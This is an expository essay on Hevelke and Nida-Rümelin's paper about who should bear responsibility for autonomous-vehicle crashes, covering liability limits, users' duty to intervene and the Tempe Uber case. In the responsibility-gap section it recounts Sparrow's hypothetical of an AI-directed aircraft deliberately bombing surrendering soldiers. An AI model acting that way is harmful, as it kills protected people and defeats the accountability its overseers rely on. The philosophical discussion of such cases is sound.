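# Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin on who is responsible when self-driving cars crash

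## The paper, its question and the kinds of responsibility involved

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) is a paper in applied ethics about who should answer for the harm caused by crashes of autonomous vehicles, meaning cars that travel on the roads without direct human control. When a person drives, the search for someone to blame usually starts with the driver. An autonomous vehicle has no driver, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider the company that built the car, the "user" (its owner or passenger; they do not distinguish the two), and everybody else who uses such cars. They ask what would be morally right rather than what any country's law requires, though much of what they say concerns how states should write their laws.

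Both philosophers worked at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* received their manuscript in March 2014, put the paper online on 11 June and printed it in 2015 (volume 21, pages 619–630), so some writers date it 2014 and others 2015. Nida-Rümelin had already written about three subjects that reappear in the paper. He had published a critique of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, co-written a book on the ethics of risk, and published an article called "There is no moral luck".

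The authors acknowledge money from European Union grant 289092, which funded RoboLaw, a research project on how law and ethics should deal with robots. According to RoboLaw's *Project Description*, the project began in March 2012 with about €1.5 million from the EU, and the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa coordinated it. The Munich team led the work on ethics and supplied the ethical background for the project's main product, which CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists as guidelines for the European Commission on regulating robotics.

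Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that manufacturers should remain liable for crashes, but only within limits, because unlimited liability might stop them from developing cars that save lives. Users may have a duty to intervene (to watch the road and take over to prevent a crash) for as long as people can really do this, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin expect to be a transitional period. After that, they argue, all users should share the cost of crashes through a tax or mandatory insurance. They reject holding each user personally responsible for whatever his or her own car happens to hit.

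Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin assume throughout that engineers will be able to build autonomous vehicles that have fewer and less severe accidents than cars with an average driver. If that is false, they write, their questions are moot. The evidence on this point belongs with the case for limiting manufacturers' liability, which depends most on this assumption.

### Cars that need a supervising driver and cars that do not

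Engineers sort automated driving into numbered levels defined by the standards body SAE. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe the relevant ones in *Mind the Gaps*. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver whose hands stay on the wheel. A Level 3 system drives on highways, but a human driver must be available to resume control if it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. At Level 4, there is no backup driver, so the system must handle problems itself.

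Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin write of "fully autonomous" cars and the intermediate stages before them rather than using these levels, but their argument divides roughly between Level 3 and Level 4. Up to Level 3, the car needs a person standing by who has a duty to intervene. From Level 4 on, the person inside could be drunk or asleep, or the car could be empty and on its way to park itself. A legislator might still require someone to supervise a car that does not need it. Much of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's discussion of the duty to intervene concerns whether that requirement would be fair.

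### One crash, four kinds of responsibility

A child runs into the street from behind a group of parked cars. An autonomous vehicle is approaching at a proper speed while its user sits reading. The car cannot stop in time, and the child dies.

This is a standard example in moral philosophy, except that here the car drives itself. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss the version with a careful human driver, in an argument with the philosopher Thomas Nagel about luck. The self-driving version helps to separate four things that people may mean when they ask who was responsible.

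People who ask who is responsible may be asking who or what caused the death, and someone can be a cause without having done anything wrong. The car caused it, and so, in a sense, did the user who set out that morning, the engineers who designed the braking system, the people who parked along the kerb, and the child.

They may be asking who is blameworthy, meaning who deserves moral criticism for an act or omission. Philosophers commonly set two conditions for this, both of which go back to Aristotle. Burton and colleagues state them as control over the action and knowledge of what one was doing and its probable consequences. The user, who was reading, had neither. The user knew the general risk that cars sometimes kill people, but had no warning about this child on this street. Ignorance that comes from negligence is no excuse, however, so the verdict would change if the user had ignored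 a safety update for months, or if the manufacturer had known that the sensors tended to miss small children and sold the car anyway.

A lawyer for the parents would be more interested in liability, an obligation to pay for harm. Someone can owe compensation without deserving blame; the legal term for this is strict liability. A person may also behave badly and owe nothing in law. If nobody is liable, the parents bear the loss, a situation Burton and colleagues call a liability gap.

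Criminal guilt is different again. When the state convicts someone, it punishes them and publicly declares that they did wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin follow the legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch in holding that this declaration must be true. If a court convicted the user who was reading of killing the child through inattention, when no amount of attention would have helped, it would be declaring something false about that user.

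So a person can be one of the causes of the death, deserve no blame for it, be innocent of any crime and still owe a share of the compensation. The paper recommends something very close to this for users of fully autonomous cars.

### What "responsible" means in the paper

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not always distinguish these meanings. When they discuss manufacturers, responsibility mostly means tort liability, the duty under civil law to compensate people one has harmed. When they discuss the duty to intervene, it mostly means blame. The user would be liable because he or she failed to pay attention, and the authors object that this accusation may be false.

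Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin use the word "responsible" least consistently when discussing the last option, in which the user has no duty to intervene but still answers for crashes. In the abstract they describe this user as "(financially, not criminally) responsible", but in the body of the paper the same user is "morally responsible for possible accidents". They explain in a footnote that they are borrowing the legal term "strict liability" for a moral position, on which the user has some moral responsibility for the accident despite having had no duty to prevent it.

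On a charitable reading, these statements are compatible, with "moral" describing the reason for the obligation and "financial" describing what it consists of. On this reading, users ought to pay for the damage because they choose to take part in a practice that endangers other people. This fits Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's Scenario A, in which users share responsibility for the general risk of using such cars. The authors say explicitly there that users have done nothing blameworthy.

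The reading works less well for Scenario B, in which each user answers personally for the crashes of his or her own car. Here Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin speak of focusing "the blame" on the person using the vehicle. While arguing against Scenario B, they also claim that no driver who hits somebody is ever absolutely without fault, because every driver knowingly took a risk, and they immediately add that some sort of liability is always justifiable. But users in Scenario A knowingly take the same risk. If taking that risk is a small fault, they are slightly at fault too, and the statement that they did nothing blameworthy needs qualifying. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not address this.

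The ambiguity matters because an objection to blaming people doesn't necessarily apply to making them pay. The user who could not have saved the child has a very strong complaint against a conviction, and a strong one against any official finding that inattention caused the death. The same user would have a much weaker complaint about a yearly premium that every other user also pays.

### The responsibility gap

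Philosophers had been worrying about a related problem for ten years by then. Andreas Matthias gave it its current name in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. Matthias had worked as a programmer before moving into robot ethics. His article was slow to become famous, and The Irish Times (2023) quotes the Galway lecturer John Danaher calling it "an obscure article in an obscure journal".

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. For ordinary machines, this makes it clear who is responsible. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes on both control and responsibility. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since nobody expects candles to do that.

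Machines that learn while they operate do not fit this division. In one of Matthias's cases, which is similar to the crash described above, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and gallops into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to foresee it. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be justly responsible. This is the responsibility gap. Giving up such machines would avoid it, but Matthias does not consider this realistic.

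Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so the gap is in both blame and liability. In a footnote, however, he names taxation and insurance as ways society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal, made a decade later, is in outline the same, although Matthias does not present the idea as a way to close the gap.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the worry to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the bombing, though none that would justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there is no human pilot.

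Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, but thinks this would be fair only if they had been negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, the risk passed to whoever sent it into battle. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

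The commanding officer gave the order and so accepted the risk, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, and the more it really does so, the less control the officer has over who dies.

The machine is the only candidate left, but to hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a being that can suffer, in a way that would make others feel they had wronged it if it proved to be innocent. No machine in the foreseeable future will meet that condition. Sparrow also holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, and so concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot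 Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument. Danaher adds that the law already has doctrines for people who act through others, such as the one that makes commanders answer for crimes they should have known about and failed to stop. However, these doctrines are hard to apply when nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin examine nearly the same candidates for responsibility as Sparrow, with the manufacturer in place of the programmers and the user in place of the officer, but they never consider blaming the car. They also use essentially the artillery argument to make users answer for crashes that no user could prevent, on the grounds that the user took the risk of using the vehicle, knowing that it might cause accidents. Sparrow rejects this reasoning for the officer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin can accept it for users because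 they are looking only for someone to pay, rather than someone to try for a war crime. If their scheme works, it closes the liability gap, and the parents of the dead child receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not present their paper as a contribution to this debate. They never use the term "responsibility gap", and their list of eighteen references includes neither Matthias nor Sparrow. The problem they discuss also differs from Matthias's, whose gap arises because the machine's behaviour changes as it learns. Their 2014 paper does not cover how the car's software works, and they argue that the car's users lack control because people cannot stay alert and react fast enough.

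Later writers on the responsibility gap have nonetheless listed the paper alongside Matthias and Sparrow. Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), published in the same journal, treats self-driving cars and autonomous weapons together as sources of worry about responsibility gaps and retribution gaps. In a retribution gap, people want to see someone punished but nobody deserves it. Writers still disagree about whether the responsibility gap exists at all. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, defends the view that autonomous AI does not cause one.

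In the two years after the paper appeared, much of the philosophical writing on self-driving cars was about how a car should behave when it can no longer avoid a crash and its programming determines who gets hurt. Writers usually cited Noah Goodall and Patrick Lin on that problem, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin on responsibility. Hevelke also wrote about unavoidable crashes in the German article *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, which discusses programming a car to weigh potential victims against one another, but the paper with Nida-Rümelin covers the subject in only one footnote.

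## Why the paper would limit manufacturers' liability

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin start with the manufacturer because it is the most obvious party to hold responsible. The company built the car and the system that drives it. If that system tends to cause accidents in certain situations, the company probably knew or should have known, and it sold the car anyway. Their argument for limiting its liability anyway runs like this, although they do not number the steps:

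1. Autonomous vehicles would kill and injure fewer people than cars with average drivers do.
2. If manufacturers bore the main responsibility for crashes, the cost might stop them from developing these cars.
3. Protecting citizens from death and injury is a central task of the state, so the state has a strong moral reason to help the cars along, unless doing so violates somebody's rights.
4. Introducing the cars violates nobody's rights if it raises nobody's ex ante risk, meaning a person's chance of harm judged when the decision is made.
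5. So, if no identifiable group faces a higher risk, the state should design liability law in a way that helps companies develop and improve the cars.

The argument does not require a large improvement in safety. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin note that even 5% fewer deaths would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States, and they think this would outweigh worries about car users' privacy or extra miles driven. They leave open whether any group would face a higher risk. Most of their own reasoning concerns rights.

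### How a safer car could cost its maker more

The claim about liability comes from two American legal scholars, Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*. They worry that a car can prevent many crashes and still leave its maker paying for more of them than makers pay for now. They cite a US government study of 5,471 crashes, in which the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and a vehicle problem was the main cause of only 130. If autonomous vehicles had prevented 80% of those crashes, about 1,100 would have remained, and with no driver to blame, victims would have looked to the manufacturer in most of them.

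The manufacturer could argue in court that its car is safer than a human driver. Marchant and Lindor expect this defence to fail because American courts usually judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. They therefore compare the car with a slightly better version of the same car. After a crash, the victim's expert can almost always describe a small change to the system that would have prevented it. The manufacturer loses because the change would have cost little and somebody has died. In principle, only what the company knew when it built the car should count, but Marchant and Lindor doubt that courts can put hindsight aside.

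Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin take their evidence from other products. Vaccine makers faced so many lawsuits over rare injuries that Congress limited their liability in 1986. In the 1990s, General Motors faced a lawsuit over a pickup truck whose fuel tank sat outside the frame. The company argued that the truck was at least as safe overall as most vehicles, but the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. They also mention "betrayal aversion", people's strong reaction against a safety device that itself causes harm.

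These cases show that overall safety is a poor defence in court, but they are weaker evidence that liability keeps safer products off the market. Carmakers also lost lawsuits over airbags, which became standard equipment anyway, partly because regulators required them. Marchant and Lindor say only that the burden "may be prohibitive" if there are many such cases. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote this sentence, so their argument also rests on a possibility.

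### What manufacturers would still owe

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say that manufacturers' liability should stop short of the point where developing the cars becomes too risky for the companies. They think it is probably possible to design partial liability that still encourages companies to improve the cars. They do not propose a cap or a legal rule, and they leave the details to others because ethics cannot settle them.

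Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reject full protection from liability. They agree with Marchant and Lindor's warning that a company that never pays for crashes has less reason to make small improvements in safety, and they add that some responsibility for accidents is morally desirable in itself. They also think a company that knowingly sells a dangerous car should remain liable. Their example is the Ford Pinto. They say Ford knew the car had major safety defects but sold it anyway because it considered the repairs too expensive.

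It's harder to say what would count as a Pinto in software. In a footnote, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote the writer Walter Olson's point that any position for a fuel tank makes some accidents worse and prevents others, and they expect similar choices in self-driving systems. For example, a car that brakes for every uncertain shape will hit fewer pedestrians but be rear-ended more often. Its maker knows that either setting will injure people. The company would be like Ford if it had also found a setting that was better overall and rejected it to save money. A victim would usually need the company's internal records to show this, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not discuss who should have to prove what.

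Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit manufacturers' liability but keep part of it. Some readers think they would remove it altogether. Nyholm, for example, summarises them as arguing that manufacturers "shouldn't be held responsible" for crashes, because being held responsible might discourage them from developing the cars. He gives their reason correctly but overstates their position. The mistake is understandable, because they turn from manufacturers to users as "an alternative" and do not mention the Pinto until their conclusion.

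### Lin's objection: different people would die

The main moral objection they consider comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*. Lin supposes that autonomous vehicles halve the number of deaths on American roads, which was then about 32,000 a year. The net saving of 16,000 lives might consist of 20,000 people saved and 4,000 new deaths caused by the cars. Those 4,000 people would have lived if nobody had introduced the cars.

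Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that a liberal democracy must protect each person's right to life and may not trade it for benefits to others, however large. If introducing autonomous vehicles meant sacrificing 4,000 people to save 20,000, they would have to oppose it, even though a consequentialist could defend it on the grounds that 16,000 fewer people would die.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that introducing autonomous vehicles would not be a sacrifice, because whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the chances at the time, not on what happens later. They imagine a man who has to get from Egypt to South Africa and has good reason to think that flying is much safer than going by boat. A friend advises him to fly. The advice is good even though the plane crashes and a colleague who takes the boat has a pleasant journey. They say the same about seatbelts and modern windscreens.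 A glued-in windscreen can delay rescuers long enough for an injured person to bleed to death, but having it was in that person's interest because it made surviving a crash more likely. If autonomous vehicles lower everyone's risk, introducing them is in everyone's interest, including that of the 4,000.

The traveller chooses his own risk, though, and a seatbelt mainly affects the person wearing it, while a pedestrian hit by an autonomous vehicle did not choose the risk. The reply can still hold, because pedestrians also benefit if the cars make walking safer, but somebody has to check whether they do.

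Lin also gives a harder case, in which the cars save all 32,000 people who would have died but kill 31,000 others. He expects people to hesitate over this, even though 1,000 fewer people die. On the ex ante view, introducing the cars is acceptable as long as everyone's risk falls, even by only 3%.

Lin answers his own objection, though Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not mention this. He writes that road accidents already kill people arbitrarily and unpredictably, so there is no reason why today's victims should be the ones to die, and that nobody has a right not to be the victim of an accident. His answer removes an objection to self-driving cars, while Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reply also gives each person a reason to want them.

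Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call Lin's worry "the non-identity problem", and Lin himself compares it to the philosopher Derek Parfit's problem of that name. The name does not really fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that the problem is about people who have not yet been conceived and whose existence depends on what others choose. In Parfit's example, a community uses up its natural resources, and people living centuries later have worse lives as a result. If the community had conserved the resources, people would have conceived children at different times and those descendants would never have existed, so it is hard to say that the choice was bad for them.

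Lin points out that his 4,000 victims already exist. Without the cars they would have gone on living, so they can say exactly how the cars made them worse off. They object that the state exchanged their lives for other people's, and the ex ante reply addresses that objection. Autonomous vehicles would raise a true non-identity problem only for later generations, since changes in how people travel also change who is born.

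### When one group's risk rises

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that their reply fails if the cars raise the risk for an identifiable group. Imagine a country where autonomous vehicles detect other cars very well but bicycles rather badly:

| | People | Deaths a year before | Deaths a year after | Risk per 100,000 before | Risk per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 100 million | 28,000 | 11,500 | 28 | 11.5 |
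| Cyclists | 10 million | 4,000 | 4,500 | 40 | 45 |
| Everyone | 110 million | 32,000 | 16,000 | 29.1 | 14.5 |

The total number of deaths falls by half, as in Lin's example. But the cars are not in the cyclists' interest, because they raise the cyclists' risk from the start.

The example assumes that cyclists never travel by car. For someone who cycles and also uses cars as much as the average occupant, the risk from cycling would rise by 5 per 100,000 and the risk from car travel would fall by 16.5 per 100,000, so they would be safer overall. Whether any group is worse off therefore depends partly on how people are grouped.

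Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say that such a group could pose "a major ethical problem", but they don't say what the state should do about it. If the interests of a majority can never outweigh an individual's right to life, the state should presumably keep the cars off the road until they stop endangering cyclists. But applied strictly, the same principle would forbid a bypass that makes a whole town safer while raising the risk for a few families living beside it.

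### Judging risks before or after the outcome

Philosophers disagree about whether ex ante risk is what matters. Much of the debate is among contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is right only if one can justify it to each person individually. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not present themselves as contractualists, but their reply to Lin also appeals to what one can justify to each person.

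Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, uses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick to explain the dispute between judging a choice by its outcome and judging it ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Someone who judges by the outcome will choose the first vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Someone who judges ex ante will choose the second, because it gives every child better prospects. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, its expected value for each child is 9.99. Frick prefers the second vaccine because one can tell each child that it was the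 best choice for him or her. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make a similar argument about windscreens.

Rüger objects that this makes ignorance too important. Suppose a vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children with a particular gene. Doctors have tested everyone, but a computer failure has erased the names. Each child's chance of survival now looks like 99.9%, so under the ex ante view, the vaccine is permissible. If the doctors recover the names, it becomes impermissible, although nothing about the vaccine has changed.

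The same could happen with cars. Suppose a car's sensors often fail to recognise people who walk with crutches, and nobody has tested for this. On the available evidence, everybody's risk falls. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin write of an "identifiable" group, which could include a group that nobody has identified yet. If it does, manufacturers or regulators would have to look for such groups before claiming that nobody's risk rises. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not say how hard they would have to look. According to Rüger, Frick would not demand a very expensive test.

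Judging by outcomes is also problematic because it seems to forbid air travel, which few people would accept. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance of being hit by falling debris, so some will almost certainly be severely injured. Such an injury is worse than anything travellers would suffer if they had to stay on the ground.

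That view does not clearly support Lin's objection either. A person killed by an autonomous vehicle loses their life, but so does a person who dies because no such vehicle was there to save them. Their complaints are equally strong, so the deaths the cars cause are not enough on their own to condemn the cars.

The ex ante view can also permit more than Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do. In the example above, a cyclist can object to an extra risk of 5 per 100,000. If the state banned the cars, each car occupant could object to an extra risk of 16.5 per 100,000. An ex ante contractualist who compares one person's complaint with another's would therefore allow the cars if nothing else mattered. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's strict statements about rights rule out this comparison.

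Endörfer also argues that the ex ante view is callous towards people who are actually hurt. If an injured person's complaint is only about having faced a tiny risk, the view can justify compensation for the tiny risk but not for a lost arm. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin need a separate reason to compensate victims in full, and theirs is that users decided to take part in a dangerous practice. That reason matters more if manufacturers' liability is limited, because somebody else has to pay the rest, perhaps through insurance that pays victims first.

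### Evidence from driverless taxis

In 2014 nobody could check whether driverless cars would be safer. There is now substantial evidence from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This is far more than the 5% that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin thought would be enough, though it covers only one company's cars in the places where it operates. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because there is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads. At that rate there would be only about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, too few for a precise comparison.

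An earlier study, published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, separated the results by type of road user and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles. By these figures, real cyclists are much better off than the invented ones. The figures are rates per mile, and cheap driverless travel could put more cars on the road, but traffic would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel out an 82% reduction. The figures do not rule out a higher risk for a smaller group, such as people using wheelchairs.

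The evidence on liability is less direct. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, called manufacturers' worries about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment and concluded that the companies were "rightfully concerned". Taeihagh and Lim (2018), in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, found that most governments had avoided strict rules in order to promote the technology, and that the US federal government had set no nationwide rules on who is liable. Waymo has grown to more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, even though crash victims can sue it. A jury has also found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in which a driver was supposed to be supervising the car.

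Liability has not stopped driverless cars, but it may have slowed them, or kept out smaller companies that, unlike Alphabet, could not survive a large verdict. Waymo's safety record also makes liability cheaper. A manufacturer whose cars prevent 5% of crashes could be liable for most of the other 95%, while one whose cars prevent 82% has far fewer to pay for. The case for limiting liability is therefore strongest for cars only slightly safer than human drivers, and it weakens as the cars get safer.

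### Germany and the European Union

Nida-Rümelin spoke to Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which published its report in 2017. The commission accepted much of the argument about safety, and held that the state should license automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. But it did not recommend limiting manufacturers' liability to encourage development. It expected responsibility to move from drivers to manufacturers and operators, and wanted ordinary product liability principles to apply. Companies would also have to monitor the systems they had already sold and improve them where possible and reasonable.

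The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further in the same direction. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective driving system can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. When judges decide whether a product was defective, they can consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold, and they can order companies to disclose evidence. Countries can also no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, as the old rules allowed.

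Manufacturers keep one important defence, although member states may restrict it. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. This protects some of the companies that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to protect, and would not help a company that knew about a defect, as they say Ford did. But it does not cover the case that worries Marchant and Lindor most, in which an expert explains after the crash how the company could have found and fixed the problem.

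## When a user can be blamed for not intervening

If manufacturers' liability has limits, one alternative is to give users a duty to intervene and hold them responsible for crashes they fail to prevent. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this duty for as long as it makes the roads safer. In their example, autonomous vehicles cut accidents by 15%, and watchful users lower the death rate by another 15%. If there were 32,000 American road deaths a year, as in Lin's example, the cars would reduce the total to 27,200, and watchful users would reduce it further to about 23,100. Users' attention would save about 4,000 lives a year, which is a strong reason to require it.

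A duty to intervene would also make the cars much less useful. Nobody could sleep on the way, travel home drunk, send the children to school alone or let the car park itself. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say these losses are "not of immediate ethical relevance", though at least one might be, since a drunk person who isn't allowed to use an autonomous vehicle might drive an ordinary car instead. They give more weight to the effect on disabled and elderly people who cannot drive, and who would lose the chance to travel alone by car. The duty would probably still be justified if it saved 4,000 lives, but it might not be if it saved only a handful.

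Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also limit the duty to intervene to cases where the user could reasonably have been expected to see the danger coming and react in time.

### When blame becomes defamation

Their objection to the duty arises once the cars drive at least as safely as an average person. In steps, it is:

1. A state that holds a user responsible for failing to intervene publicly blames that person's inattention for an injury or death.
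2. When a state officially blames someone, the accusation must be true.
3. Inattention is to blame for the harm only if an attentive user could have prevented it.
4. Users of sophisticated autonomous vehicles typically cannot foresee such accidents, react fast enough or stay attentive for long enough.
5. So the state would typically be blaming people falsely, which is moral defamation.

The second step is Simester and von Hirsch's rule for criminal convictions, which they defend partly on the ground that people have a moral right not to have the state falsely label them criminals. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin extend the rule to any public accusation that someone's negligence killed another person. The extension is plausible when a court finds that a named user's carelessness killed a child, but much less plausible when an insurer pays the child's parents, because nobody has accused the user of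 anything.

The fourth step is a claim about what people can do, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call their view of it an educated guess. They expect dangers to be hard to spot, partly because there is no visibly tired or angry driver to serve as a warning. They add that users might take over when nothing was wrong and cause a crash. As the cars improve, such crashes could outnumber the ones that users prevent.

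### Watching for 133 years

The paper's main evidence about attention is that cars in Germany had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suppose that an autonomous vehicle might have one about every 2 million kilometres. Someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would then have to watch the road for about 133 years to meet one such accident. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, that is 40,000 hours of watching for an emergency that may last a few seconds. If a car cut the German rate by 82%, the reduction in injury crashes that Fortune reported for Waymo, the wait would be about 540 years.

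This somewhat exaggerates the boredom, because the German figure leaves out accidents in which nobody was hurt, and users would also see near misses. But some accidents would be impossible for any user to prevent, so chances to intervene usefully might be even rarer.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also cite a test-track study, using a summary by Noah Goodall. Subjects rode around an empty track in cars that could keep to their lane. A quarter of them read while the car drove, even with a researcher present, and subjects looked away and did other things more often than when driving themselves. The summary omits the number of subjects. People might also pay more attention in traffic, since an empty track is a fairly safe place to read. More importantly, the study found that people don't pay attention, but the argument depends on their being unable to.

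*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), provides better evidence of inability. It reviews studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring that found "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor an automated system less well than they should. The NTSB concludes that humans are "very poor" at such monitoring. People are also worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. If so, users will tend to supervise a safer car less reliably.

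Cameras that detect where the user is looking could help, but Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who mention them, doubt that they would be enough. Uber's test programme is an example of what reliable supervision might take. After the fatal crash that the NTSB investigated, Uber put two employees in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that tracked whether the person in that seat was watching the road. If that person looked away for several seconds, the system alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor. Of these measures, a private user travelling alone would have only the camera.

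### Helping overall and having a chance in one crash

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin use two standards without separating them. They say the duty to intervene is legitimate as long as it reduces accidents compared with letting the cars drive without intervention. They also say nobody should be held responsible if the average driver had no real chance of preventing the accident, either in that case or in principle.

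A duty to intervene can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose autonomous vehicles get into 1,000 situations a year that will end in a crash unless somebody intervenes, and attentive users can prevent 150 of these crashes. The duty is worth having because of those 150, but in the other 850 cases the user could not have prevented the crash, and blaming them for inattention would be defamation.

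The obvious solution is to keep the duty but blame users only for crashes that attention would have prevented. The limit that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin place on the duty also suggests this solution. Courts would then have to work out what an attentive user would have seen and done in each crash, and decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. If users had to prove that watching would have made no difference, courts would wrongly blame some users for whom this was true but who could not prove it.

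The state could also accuse users only of neglecting their duty to watch the road. A user who watched a film neglected that duty, whether or not paying attention would have saved anyone. The state could fine that user without claiming that they caused a death, so the fine would not be defamation.

Users can also be blameworthy for earlier choices. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot brake, but people blame him for setting out tired. The same reasoning applies to a user who has a duty to intervene and travels while drowsy, but not to a rested, conscientious user whose attention fades after hours in which nothing has happened. That user's only earlier choice was to travel in the car, which the law allowed.

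When a user was not watching, we should ask whether an attentive person would have had time to prevent the crash and whether this user could have stayed attentive. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think the answer to both questions will usually be no. In the two best-known American cases, however, an attentive person would have had time.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was looking down. According to the NTSB, the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. After each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact,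 but Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, partly to let the human take over.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash, so an accusation that Vasquez's inattention contributed to the death would be true. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but Vasquez had longer than that.

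It is harder to say whether Vasquez could have stayed attentive. The NTSB found that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and that her phone was streaming a television show throughout. This looks like a choice rather than a lapse. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying that she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

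The NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's failure to guard against it among the contributing causes. Five months before the crash, Uber had begun sending out cars with one employee instead of two. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

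Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reported that the conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

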